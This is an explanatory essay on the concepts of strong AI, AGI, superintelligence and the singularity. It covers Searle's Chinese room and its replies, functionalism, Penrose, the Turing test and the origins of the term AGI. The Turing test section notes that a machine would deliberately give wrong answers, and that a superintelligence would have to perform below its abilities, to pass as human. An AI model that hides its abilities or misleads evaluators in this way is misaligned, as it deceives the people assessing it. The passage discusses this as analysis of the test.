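# Strong AI, Superhuman AI and the Technological Singularity: How the Ideas Were Defined and Argued Over

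## What is the difference between strong AI, AGI, superhuman AI and the singularity?

Strong AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI), superhuman AI and the technological singularity are four terms for what computers might one day become or bring about. Strong AI began as a term in philosophy, AGI first appeared in a paper on nanotechnology and international security, and a science-fiction writer made the singularity famous. In ordinary use, their meanings have come to overlap. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 2011 *New Yorker* article that uses the word for the moment when AI becomes at least as strong as humankind. The dictionary's own definition includes both a radical transformation of society and the overtaking of human intelligence.

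Somebody who expects "strong AI" within ten years could have any of these claims in mind:

- A machine will have a mind. It will understand what it reads, in the way that a person does.
- A machine will have broad abilities. It will cope with most of the intellectual work that people do, including tasks that are new to it.
- A machine will have better abilities than any person.
- History will change course because of such machines.

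### What each term names

Strong AI was originally a claim about minds. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, introduced the term in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) for the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". He contrasted it with weak AI, which treats the computer only as a powerful tool for studying minds. His definition concerns programs rather than machines in general, so he could reject strong AI and still hold that an artificial machine with a nervous system enough like ours could certainly think.

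Narrow AI and AGI differ in the breadth of what they can do, regardless of what goes on inside them. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, is competent in one task or a small family of tasks. AGI has broad competence that transfers to new tasks, usually measured against human ability. Human-level AI can do about what a human can across intellectual tasks. Many later writers also call this strong AI, so the term needs the qualifier "in Searle's sense" when it means the thesis about minds. Some also use "strong AGI" loosely for the more demanding versions of AGI.

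There are several terms for machines that outdo people. I. J. Good, a British statistician, wrote of an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. The more common term today is superintelligence, which means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The phrase "virtually all domains" matters because adding machines have long beaten people at arithmetic.

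The technological singularity is a hypothesised point in history at which technological change, usually driven by superhuman intelligence, breaks with everything that came before. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, described it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) as a point "where our models must be discarded". The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a place at which a quantity becomes infinite or the usual equations stop working.

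### One machine in five versions

The table describes five versions of a computer that an insurance company might buy to deal with its post.

| The machine | Has a mind | Has broad abilities | Outdoes people | Changes history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It sorts letters badly, but with some dim understanding of them | Yes | No | No | No |
| It does any office task about as well as a clerk, and understands nothing | No | Yes | No | No |
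| It sorts letters faster and better than any clerk, can do nothing else, and understands nothing | No | No | Only at sorting | No |
| It outperforms every person in every subject and understands nothing, but takes ten years over each reply | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| It sorts letters badly and without understanding, but belongs to a vast network of machines and people that together become superintelligent | No | No | No | Yes |

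Animals are a fair comparison for the first version. Most people think a mouse has some sort of mind but don't expect it to do a person's job.

One combination is missing because a machine that beats everybody at everything cannot also be narrow. A broad machine, however, need not be better than people. The clerk's equal in the second row could learn to design computers and become one more competent member of the design team, without ever improving itself. Whether many such machines would speed up progress depends on factors that the term "human-level" does not specify: how many copies people could afford to run, how fast the copies worked, and how much harder each further improvement was to find.

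The bottom row depends on which definition of the singularity is used. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, but he thought it could come from a single computer, a large network together with its users, very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. An older version does not require superhuman intelligence. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind.

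### The Turing test

Arguments over whether machines can think usually start from a test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman, who are both out of sight, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, so the interrogator has to tell a man from a computer. This version is roughly what people now mean by the Turing test.

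Answers are typed so that the interrogator can't judge by looks or voice, and Turing saw no point in giving a thinking machine artificial skin. The interrogator can ask almost anything that can be put into words. Turing's examples include requests for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a move in a chess position and the sum of 34957 and 70764. In his example, the answer to the sum is given after about 30 seconds as 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but he later explains that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately give wrong answers to arithmetic problems, since perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

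So the test measures how closely a machine resembles a human being over a wide range of subjects. A superintelligence would have to perform below its abilities to pass. A machine that thought in an inhuman way might fail, so failure shows little about whether a machine can think. Turing admitted that this objection was "a very strong one", and answered only that it need not trouble anybody if a machine did pass.

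People disagree about what passing Turing's test would show. Turing quoted the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions that it felt. Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this standard would leave each of us unable to know that anybody else thinks. In daily life we rely on what he called a "polite convention" that everyone does. He also pointed out that examiners already use a version of the test, the oral examination, to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it parrot fashion. Searle later argued that a system could pass the test without understanding anything. He supported this with the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of the characters.

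Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He did not set a pass mark, but some later contests used this forecast to set theirs at 30 per cent of judges fooled.

### Programs and the machines that run them

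The dispute over strong AI in Searle's sense depends on the difference between a program, which is a set of instructions, and a computer, which is the physical machine that carries them out.

Turing explained a digital computer by comparing it to a human clerk who does calculations and must follow a book of rules exactly. The machine has a store in place of the clerk's paper, an executive unit that performs single operations such as addition, and a control that ensures the instructions are followed in order. The rule book is also kept in the store, as numbers. For example, 6809430217 is an instruction to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in position 4302. The last two digits, 17, specify the operation, in this case addition.

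Other instructions let the next step depend on the results so far: if position 4505 contains 0, obey the instruction in position 6707, and otherwise continue in order. This allows a short program to repeat the same steps until some condition holds. Turing compared it to a mother who wants her son to call at the cobbler's every day on his way to school. She can ask him each morning, or she can put up one notice in the hall reminding him to call, which he is to destroy on the day he comes home with the shoes.

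People can make one machine do very different work by changing its program. Turing called digital computers universal because any of them, given enough storage and speed, can mimic every machine that moves in distinct steps from one state to another. The same program can also run on very different machines. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design that he never completed, was to work with wheels and cards. Turing estimated that it would have been about a hundredth as fast as the Manchester computer of his own day, but in principle it could have done the same computations, so electricity was not the important part. Searle took a more extreme example from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who had shown in detail how to build a computer out of a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones.

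If a computer had a mind, one could ask whether the program or the physical machine was responsible. According to strong AI in Searle's sense, the program would be. Its supporters must then accept that a computer made of toilet paper and stones would also have a mind if it ran the right program.

### Functionalism

Functionalism is the theory of mind that makes such a claim plausible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), it holds that what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain is the role it plays in its system, regardless of what it is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) gives the example of a mousetrap, which one might define as anything that traps or kills mice.

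Pain is the standard example, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls its own version simplistic. On this account, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state and, unless some stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. In humans, a certain kind of nerve activity might play this role. If something made of silicon played it in a Martian, the Martian would be in pain too. Philosophers call this multiple realisability.

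Functionalism appealed to people partly because it avoided problems with two older theories. Behaviourists tried to define mental states through outward behaviour alone. But a good actor can produce pain behaviour without pain, and a man who enjoys singing in the rain may believe it will rain and still leave his umbrella at home. Identity theorists equated each type of mental state with a type of brain state, which seemed to deny a mental life like ours to any creature with a different kind of brain. Functionalists accepted that mental states are inner states, but did not require them to be made of any particular material.

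The philosopher Hilary Putnam took his version, in the 1960s, more or less directly from the digital computer. A creature with a mind, he proposed, works by a table of rules of this form:

*If the machine is in state S<sub>i</sub> and receives input I<sub>j</sub>, it goes into state S<sub>k</sub> and produces output O<sub>l</sub>.*

Putnam preferred a table of probabilities to one of fixed outcomes. In both kinds of table, mental states are the states S. For example, believing that it will rain might be a state that leads someone to take an umbrella after seeing the weather report, but only if they also want to stay dry. Such a table is a program, so different kinds of hardware can run it.

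One drawback is that each S describes the condition of the entire machine at a given moment, whereas a person has many beliefs and pains at once. Most functionalists now follow a method of David Lewis's, which builds on the work of Frank Ramsey. They write down a whole theory of how mental states interact, replace the name of every mental state with a variable, and claim that states with those relations exist. For the theory of pain above, the result is:

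*There are states x, y, z and w such that bodily injury tends to cause x, and x tends to produce y, z and w, and x tends to produce wincing or moaning.*

No mental word remains, and whatever fills the place of x is pain.

A functionalist need not accept the Turing test as proof of a mind. The test covers only a machine's typed answers, while functionalism also requires the right causal relations among the states that produce them. A machine could therefore pass the test and still have no mind by functionalist standards. Functionalism has no bearing on how broad a machine's abilities are, whether they exceed human abilities, or how AI might change the course of history.

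### The main texts and the fortunes of the field

Six texts fixed most of the vocabulary:

- 1965: Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, declares that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He expects it to design still better machines, in an "intelligence explosion".
- 1980: Searle defines strong and weak AI in order to attack the strong version.
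- 1983: Vinge puts the singularity into print in a column for the magazine *Omni*. He later recalled, in an interview that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes, that he had first used the term on a panel in 1982.
- 1993: Vinge expands the idea in a paper for a NASA symposium and says he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.
- 1997: Mark Gubrud, a physicist, uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a paper on nanotechnology and international security.
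- 2005: Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, publishes *The Singularity Is Near*, which puts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

AI research had more setbacks than this list suggests. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon named the field in their proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, where they hoped a small group could make a significant advance in a few weeks. Early programs proved theorems in logic and played draughts, which led researchers to make bold forecasts. A first slump followed in the 1970s. Machine translation had already disappointed its American funders, and in 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave the British research council a damning report on the field. Governments in both countries cut their support. Funding returned around 1980 with expert systems, programs that apply the rules of thumb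 of specialists in one subject, and Japan started a large national project to build computers for AI. But expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed easily outside their subject. The market for the special computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and a second slump lasted into the 1990s. Researchers call these slumps AI winters. Searle published his attack as funding was returning, and Vinge gave his NASA paper during the second winter.

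## What did Searle mean by strong AI, and did he refute it?

Searle defined strong AI as the claim that the right program gives a computer a mind and also explains how human beings think. People who quote the definition often leave out the second part. If strong AI in Searle's sense were true, a psychologist who wrote a program that understood stories would have found out how people understand stories.

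Supporters of weak AI would use the same program only to state a theory precisely and test it, and Searle had no objection to that.

One part of strong AI could be true without the other. A machine might understand stories by a method that no human brain uses, and its program would then explain nothing about people. Searle attacked both parts together because he took strong AI to rest on a single idea, that the mind is to the brain as a program is to the hardware. On that view, psychologists could find out how the mind works without studying neurons.

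### Whom Searle was attacking

Searle's main example was the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. Suppose a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or tipping. Any reader asked whether he ate the hamburger would answer no, even though this isn't stated in the story. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a "script", a stored outline of what normally happens in restaurants.

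Searle added in a note that he did not think Schank himself was committed to strong AI. He thought Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, had stated the claim more openly when they wrote in 1963 that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as human cognition. Searle liked how straightforward this was. He thought his argument would work against any computer simulation of human thought.

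### Inside the Chinese room

Searle tested strong AI by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked in the way the theory describes. He imagined the following:

1. A man who reads English but no Chinese is alone in a locked room. Chinese characters look to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. People outside pass him a batch of Chinese writing. They then pass him a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first. The rules identify the characters only by their shapes.
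3. They pass him a third batch, with more rules in English that tell him which characters to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the characters he hands back answers, and they call the English rules the program.
5. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native Chinese speaker.

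The people outside also give the man stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. From the outside, his English and Chinese answers are equally good. But he understands only the English ones and doesn't know that the Chinese ones are about restaurants.

As far as Chinese is concerned, the man does what a computer does when it runs Schank's program. He has everything the computer has and understands nothing, so Searle concluded that the computer understands nothing either. Searle put its understanding at zero, the same as a car's, rather than partial, like his own understanding of German.

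Searle was more cautious about the claim that programs explain human thought. The Chinese room has a working program but no understanding, so by his argument a program cannot be the whole explanation. He admitted he had not shown that a program couldn't be part of the explanation, and said only that nobody had given the slightest reason to believe it was.

### The premises

Ten years later, in *Scientific American* (1990), Searle claimed that strong AI "admits of a simple and decisive refutation". By then he had turned the thought experiment into a formal argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* sets out. In slightly plainer words, it runs:

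- *Premise 1:* Programs are purely formal. They consist of rules for handling symbols by their shape, which is syntax.
- *Premise 2:* Minds have contents. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and this is semantics.
- *Premise 3:* Syntax alone does not amount to semantics and is not enough to produce it.
- *Conclusion:* Programs alone do not amount to minds and are not enough to produce them.

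Philosophers call the "aboutness" in premise 2 intentionality. Beliefs, fears and desires all have intentionality because they are directed at something. The word has no special connection with intending to do something.

Searle then added another premise, that brains cause minds. It follows that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's. He meant only the powers the brain uses to produce a mind, so the requirement is less restrictive than it sounds. He allowed that Martians made of different stuff might have minds, and compared this possibility to whether some chemical other than chlorophyll could support photosynthesis.

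Most of the dispute is about premise 3. The Chinese room is meant to support it, but lecture notes on Searle from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville (SIUE) give another reason to believe it: the same formal system can have any number of meanings. A set of symbols and rules that somebody uses to record chess moves could also record the movements of goods between warehouses, and nothing in the rules would show which it was recording.

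That seems right for rules on paper, but a running program is also a physical process in which each state causes the next. Searle accepted this but thought it made no difference, because the only causal power the program itself contributes is the power to produce its own next step. Functionalists think that having a mind is having the right pattern of causes among internal states. Premise 3 therefore assumes that functionalism is false, and a functionalist who doubts the premise will look to the Chinese room for a reason to accept it.

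### The systems reply

Searle tried out the example on AI researchers before he published it, and he noted where he heard each reply. People at Berkeley told him that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stacks of characters, and that the whole system, rather than the man, understands Chinese.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the characters, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that the system can't understand Chinese either, since it is just a part of him.

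This follows only if a person must understand whatever any part of him understands, which the systems reply denies. Suppose a visitor asks the man in English whether he likes hamburgers. He answers from his own experience. If she asks in Chinese, the answer comes from the memorised program and may well be the opposite, and the man won't know what he has told her. Someone who already believes that programs can produce minds will say the man's head now contains two minds, with little contact between them.

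Searle considered a version of this and objected that the two subsystems are nothing alike. The English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, he said, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But that is how the Chinese symbols seem to the man, and the dispute is about whether they mean something to the system.

Searle had another objection, which is harder to answer. If the right input, output and program are enough for understanding, then far too many things might understand. His stomach takes in food, transforms it and passes it on, and at some level of description it carries out any number of programs. One could reply that the stomach processes food, while the room processes information. Searle answered that the Chinese characters are information only to the people outside the room, who could interpret his digestion as information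 too. According to the SIUE notes, he later came to think that strong AI was incoherent rather than false, because a physical process has no syntax until somebody treats it as having one.

This freedom of interpretation does seem to have limits. People outside the room can ask a new question about a new story and get a sensible answer. Nobody could do that with a stomach, unless the interpreter worked out the answers in advance.

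### The robot reply

Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could see, walk about, hammer nails and eat. The computer's symbols would then have some connection with the things they stand for, which the symbols in the room lack.

Searle first pointed out that this objection concedes that a program is not enough by itself, because the computer also needs the right connections with the outside world to understand. If so, strong AI as he defined it is false. He then imagined the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters that reach the man now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's limbs. The man doesn't know this, and he is still matching shapes without understanding any Chinese.

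The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended the robot reply in a commentary published with Searle's paper. The reply relies on causal theories of reference, which hold that a word refers to hamburgers because of how its use is connected with actual hamburgers. If these theories are correct, it doesn't matter that the man doesn't know where the symbols come from, because he is acting as a component of the robot, and nobody expects a component to know what the whole robot's words refer to.

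The reply therefore leaves open the possibility that a computer with a camera and limbs might understand what it sees, even if Searle is right that no program is enough by itself. He denied that too, but his argument works only if the reader agrees that the robot understands nothing because the man inside it understands nothing.

### The brain-simulator reply

Suppose instead that the program simulates every firing of every nerve cell in a native Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story and answers questions about it. Anyone who denies that the machine understands the story would then seem to have to deny that she does.

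Searle thought this an odd suggestion from supporters of strong AI, since their whole idea was that one can understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. He answered it by imagining that the man in the room operates a huge set of water pipes. Each connection corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain, and the man follows the rule book to open and close the valves. When he has turned all the right taps, the Chinese answer comes out at the far end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. He argued that the simulation copies the order in which the nerve cells fire but leaves out whatever it is about them that produces a mind.

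Philosophers had already imagined similar systems in the 1970s. Wikipedia's *Chinese room* lists Lawrence Davis's brain made of telephone lines and offices full of people, and Ned Block's brain simulation run by the entire population of China.

Paul and Patricia Churchland used such a crowd against Searle in 1990. They argued that a brain has no single worker who does everything in order, so the man should be one of a great many people who all work at once, each on a tiny part of the job. It would then be no surprise that he didn't understand the conversation. Searle responded with a "Chinese gym" full of people who speak only English, and said that neither any one of them nor the whole group would understand Chinese. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he found this utterly obvious. It is obvious for each person but much less so for the group, since a Chinese speaker's brain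 understands Chinese even though no single nerve cell in it does.

Another version of the reply, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson sets out in *Can computers become conscious?*, starts with a real brain. If surgeons replaced your nerve cells one at a time with silicon chips that did the same job, you would behave normally throughout, and it seems strange that any single chip should end your consciousness.

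Searle could reply that a brain made of the right chips would have a mind, since he had said that an artificial nervous system could think if it were sufficiently like ours. These chips send real signals to real nerves, unlike a program that only calculates what the signals would be. But he would then have to say which of the brain's physical properties the chips preserve and the water pipes lack. If he instead denies that such a brain would have a mind, he has to accept that a mind could fade away without the person ever mentioning it.

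### The other-minds reply

According to the other-minds reply, which resembles Turing's answer to Jefferson, we judge whether other people understand Chinese by what they say and do, so we should judge computers the same way. Aaronson discusses a moral version of this argument, in which the Turing test is "a plea against discrimination". In this version, we don't disregard somebody's feelings because of their skin colour, so we shouldn't disregard them because of what their brain is made of.

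Searle's short answer was that he was asking what we attribute to other people when we say they have minds, not how we know they have them. He argued that it can't be just a program and its output, since the room has both and doesn't understand anything.

Searle thought we credit dogs and apes with minds because their behaviour makes no sense otherwise and because they are visibly made of the same sort of stuff as we are. He admitted that we would also credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person, and would even find it irresistible to do so, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But once we learned that a program accounted for everything the robot did, he argued, we would no longer have reason to think it had a mind.

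That last step is open to question. Even if neuroscientists could one day explain everything a person does in terms of nerve cells, nobody would conclude that the person had no mind. Searle would say that nerve cells cause minds and programs don't, but then his reason for dismissing the robot is the conclusion he set out to prove. His Martians are also a problem for his argument. Since they might be made of anything, we could judge whether they had minds only by their behaviour and internal organisation, and he won't accept that evidence from a computer.

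### How much rests on intuition

The thought experiment shows that someone can carry out a program for answering questions in Chinese without learning Chinese. Supporters of strong AI can accept that, because they think the running program produces understanding in the system as a whole rather than in the person. Searle's reply relies mostly on how absurd this sounds. He wrote that he was embarrassed even to answer the idea that a person together with bits of paper might understand what the person alone does not.

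Intuition may be a poor guide here because nobody can picture the system properly. The story leads us to picture a man with a ledger and some scratch paper. A hypothetical language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers might use each of them in one multiplication and one addition for every word it produces. A man doing those steps by hand, at one a second, would need more than 6,000 years per word. Searle could fairly say that speed makes no difference to the principle, but it does affect how far we should trust our first reaction to the scene.

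His comparison with other simulations raises a similar difficulty. Searle wrote that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and asked why a simulation of understanding would understand anything. Rain is wet because of what it is made of, but a simulated game of chess is a real game of chess, and a pocket calculator really does get the sum right. The comparison works only if understanding is more like rain than like chess, which is what the two sides disagree about.

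Each side also accused the other of dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body. Daniel Dennett said that Searle's insistence on the first-person point of view was dualist. Searle said the same of strong AI, because if the same mind could run on nerve cells, silicon or water pipes, the brain itself wouldn't matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the debate inconclusive, and that seems fair. Searle showed that strong AI needs an argument beyond a program's good answers in Chinese, but he did not give a refutation that a functionalist has to accept.

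### Penrose's four positions

Many people remember the Chinese room as an argument that computers will never be really intelligent. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose drew a distinction that helps to clear this up. In his book *Shadows of the Mind*, he divided opinion about computers and conscious awareness into four positions:

- **A:** All thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computation is enough to produce awareness.
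- **B:** The brain's physical activity produces awareness. A computer could simulate that activity, but the simulation would not be aware of anything.
- **C:** The brain's physical activity produces awareness, and no computer could even simulate it properly.
- **D:** Science cannot explain awareness in any terms, physical or computational.

Position A is strong AI in Searle's sense. Position B is the view that a computer made of transistors might perform the same computations as a brain and not be conscious. A review of Penrose's earlier book in The New York Review of Books notes that Penrose ascribed this view to Searle. Penrose himself held position C. In a reply to his critics, he denied that computation could explain "even … the behaviour of a conscious brain" (Penrose 1996).

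Penrose's main argument relies on a theorem of Kurt Gödel's. For any consistent formal system powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic, there is a true statement that the system cannot prove. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can nevertheless see that such statements are true, so they can't be following a program. The *London Review of Books* review of *Shadows of the Mind* (1995) points out a gap in this argument. If a mathematician can see that a system is consistent and the system can't prove it, then she isn't using that system, but she may well be using another one, perhaps without knowing it.

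Positions B and C lead to different expectations about what computers will be able to do. If Penrose is right, people can do things that computers can't, and according to the *London Review of Books* review, he implies that no computer will ever pass the Turing test. Searle's argument starts with a system that has already passed it. His example works only if the man's answers are perfect, and he wrote that a system could have human capacities in some area without intentionality.

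Searle's Chinese room argument gives no reason to expect that machines will fail at any task. A computer might design bridges, run a company or prove theorems better than any human, and Searle could still say that it understood none of it. The argument therefore has no bearing on strong AI in the later sense of a machine with human-level abilities. It also offers no reassurance about what such a machine might do, since a program can beat a person at chess without knowing what a king is.

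### Do language models understand?

Language models come closer than Schank's programs did to the system that Searle imagined. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. They get their abilities from training on enormous amounts of text, not from scripts that someone wrote about restaurants, and they can discuss the burned hamburger in Chinese or English.

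Whether a model understands a story depends partly on what "understand" means. To some people, it means being able to draw the right conclusions from the story, connect it with other things and use it in new situations. Researchers can test for that ability and look inside a model to see how it does it. Searle meant that understanding requires the intrinsic intentionality of thoughts, as opposed to the derived intentionality of words on a page, which mean something only because people give them a meaning. He identified intrinsic intentionality with conscious thought, so in his sense a model that isn't conscious doesn't understand anything, however well it does on the tests.

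The most relevant recent work is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The paper starts from global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. According to this theory, many specialised processes in the brain work separately and unconsciously, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" that many of them can access. The workspace holds only a little at a time, and people can report what is in it and reason with it.

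To look for something similar in language models, Gurnee and colleagues asked which internal states make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later on. A model processes each token through a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers, *h*. For each layer *ℓ*, they calculated

*J<sub>ℓ</sub>* = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, *t′*</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>*ℓ*, *t*</sub>, for all *t′* ≥ *t*

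This measures how much a small change in the state at position *t* in the text alters the final layer, at that position and every later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 prompts to separate what a state generally disposes the model to say from how the model uses it in one particular text. Multiplying any state by *J<sub>ℓ</sub>* and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. They call this method the Jacobian lens. Only a few of these words are strongly active at once, and the model's "J-space" consists of the states that such small sets of words can combine to form.

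When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. Through the lens, they also found "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness", none of which it wrote. The model can use these states flexibly. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the research, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers suppressed the J-space altogether, the model still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but it did poorly on more complex reasoning.

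From this and other experiments, Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the J-space does several of the jobs that the theory assigns to the brain's workspace. One difference they listed is that information in the brain's workspace circulates in loops, whereas a model's passes through the layers once for each token. The lens is also crude, since it picks up only concepts that a single token can express, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. They took no position on whether models have subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the work, also says that it doesn't show whether Claude does.

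These results do count against one popular use of the Chinese room, which is to argue that a language model only looks up which symbol comes after which. A model does more than that if it has an internal state that stands for France and can use that state in several ways. For a functionalist this is the right kind of evidence, though it covers only some of the roles that make up a mind.

The findings of Gurnee and colleagues wouldn't affect Searle's argument, because they describe what the internal states do, and he allowed from the start that a program could do anything. The man in the room could work through the model's arithmetic by hand, including the J-space. At some point he would write down the numbers that researchers label "France" without knowing that they had anything to do with France. Searle would say that the label is in the researchers' minds. Models that can also process images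 wouldn't change his view, since he had already considered a version in which the man received input from a television camera.

It is hard to say what evidence would have changed Searle's view. He said that which materials can produce a mind was an empirical question, but he never identified the causal powers that brains have and computers lack, beyond saying that they depend on the brain's biology. Until somebody identifies those powers, there is no way to test whether a computer has them.

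## How did strong AI come to mean human-level AI, and what is strong AGI?

In its later sense, "strong AI" means human-level AI and has nothing to do with whether a machine has a mind. Writers kept Searle's word "strong" but gradually changed what they contrasted it with, without anyone proposing the new meaning.

The meaning first shifted in textbooks. The most widely used one, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (first published in 1995), described weak AI as the claim that machines can act as if they were intelligent, and strong AI as the further claim that machines that do so are really thinking. Searle had used "weak AI" to mean using computers to study the mind, which involved no prediction about what computers would be able to do. Russell and Norvig made it a prediction, which Penrose rejected because he thought that no computer could reproduce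 everything a conscious brain does.

Russell and Norvig also remarked that most AI researchers took weak AI for granted and didn't care about strong AI, as long as their programs worked. These researchers therefore had no use for the term "strong AI", although it sounded impressive.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used "strong AI" to mean machines at or above human ability. As the AI researcher Ben Goertzel noted in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), Kurzweil contrasted strong AI with narrow AI. Replacing "weak" with "narrow" probably did more than anything else to change the meaning of "strong AI", because the older contrast is about whether a machine has a mind, while Kurzweil's is about how broad its abilities are. Under his definition, a machine can be strong without understanding anything, and some understanding would not make a poor letter-sorting machine strong.

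In the fourth edition of their textbook, published in 2020, Russell and Norvig wrote that the definition of strong AI had shifted to mean human-level or general AI. Some writers have since stretched the term to cover what most people would call superintelligence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, for example, equates strong AI with AGI and defines AGI as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive abilities of humans".

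### Why McCarthy and Nilsson said "human-level AI"

John McCarthy and Nils Nilsson, two of the field's early researchers, avoided the confusion by writing about human-level AI. McCarthy gave a talk called *From Here to Human-Level AI* in 1996. Searle's term would have been a strange name for McCarthy's goal, since McCarthy wouldn't have regarded having a mind as the hard part. He was willing to credit very simple machines with mental states, and Searle's 1980 paper quotes him as saying that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs.

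In 2005 Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which would measure ability by useful work instead of imitation. According to *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he first required AI programs to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He then required only the potential to automate economically important jobs completely, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear, as buggy-whip making did.

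MIRI suggested making the test exact by listing the jobs and setting a vocational exam for each. A machine meant to drive lorries, for example, would take the written and driving tests for a commercial licence. MIRI doubted that any single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs, though many unusually skilled people might if they could spend a lifetime training for each job. So a machine that passed would have a wider range of skills than any actual person. "Human-level" could therefore mean equal to one person or equal to the whole workforce, and a machine that equalled the workforce would presumably take longer to build.

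### Gubrud's paper on war

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in a paper about war, Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud expected nanotechnology to produce factories that could copy themselves, and argued that rival countries with such factories could not keep a stable armed peace. If one country started to build up its weapons and another waited, the number of weapons facing the second would roughly double with each generation of factories it missed.

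AI mattered to Gubrud's argument because it could replace people, who he thought had limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War. People get tired, make mistakes and go home to rest, and they resist being herded into senseless wars. A fully automated war machine would not have these limits, even without nanotechnology.

He therefore defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" by the human work it could replace. The term covered systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included running a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. He added that such systems need not be "conscious", or have any other ability that their work didn't require; an army that no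 longer needs soldiers is equally dangerous whether or not its machines are conscious.

Gubrud also doubted that machines would stay at the human level for long. He thought that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it, because a copy of a trained system would not need twenty years of schooling and would have direct access to databases and fast calculation.

### How the term was reinvented

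AI researchers got the term from Shane Legg, not from Gubrud. Around 2002, Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book by researchers who still wanted to build machines with broad abilities. Its working title was "Real AI". Goertzel told Luke Muehlhauser in the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that he knew this was "too edgy", because narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for a better title, and Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz, but nobody had a better idea. He heard about Gubrud's paper only after he had started to use the term.

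Peter Voss, who contributed a chapter, wrote in *What is AGI?* (2017) that he, Legg and Goertzel chose the name together after some deliberation. Both accounts could be true if Legg suggested the name and all three then agreed on it.

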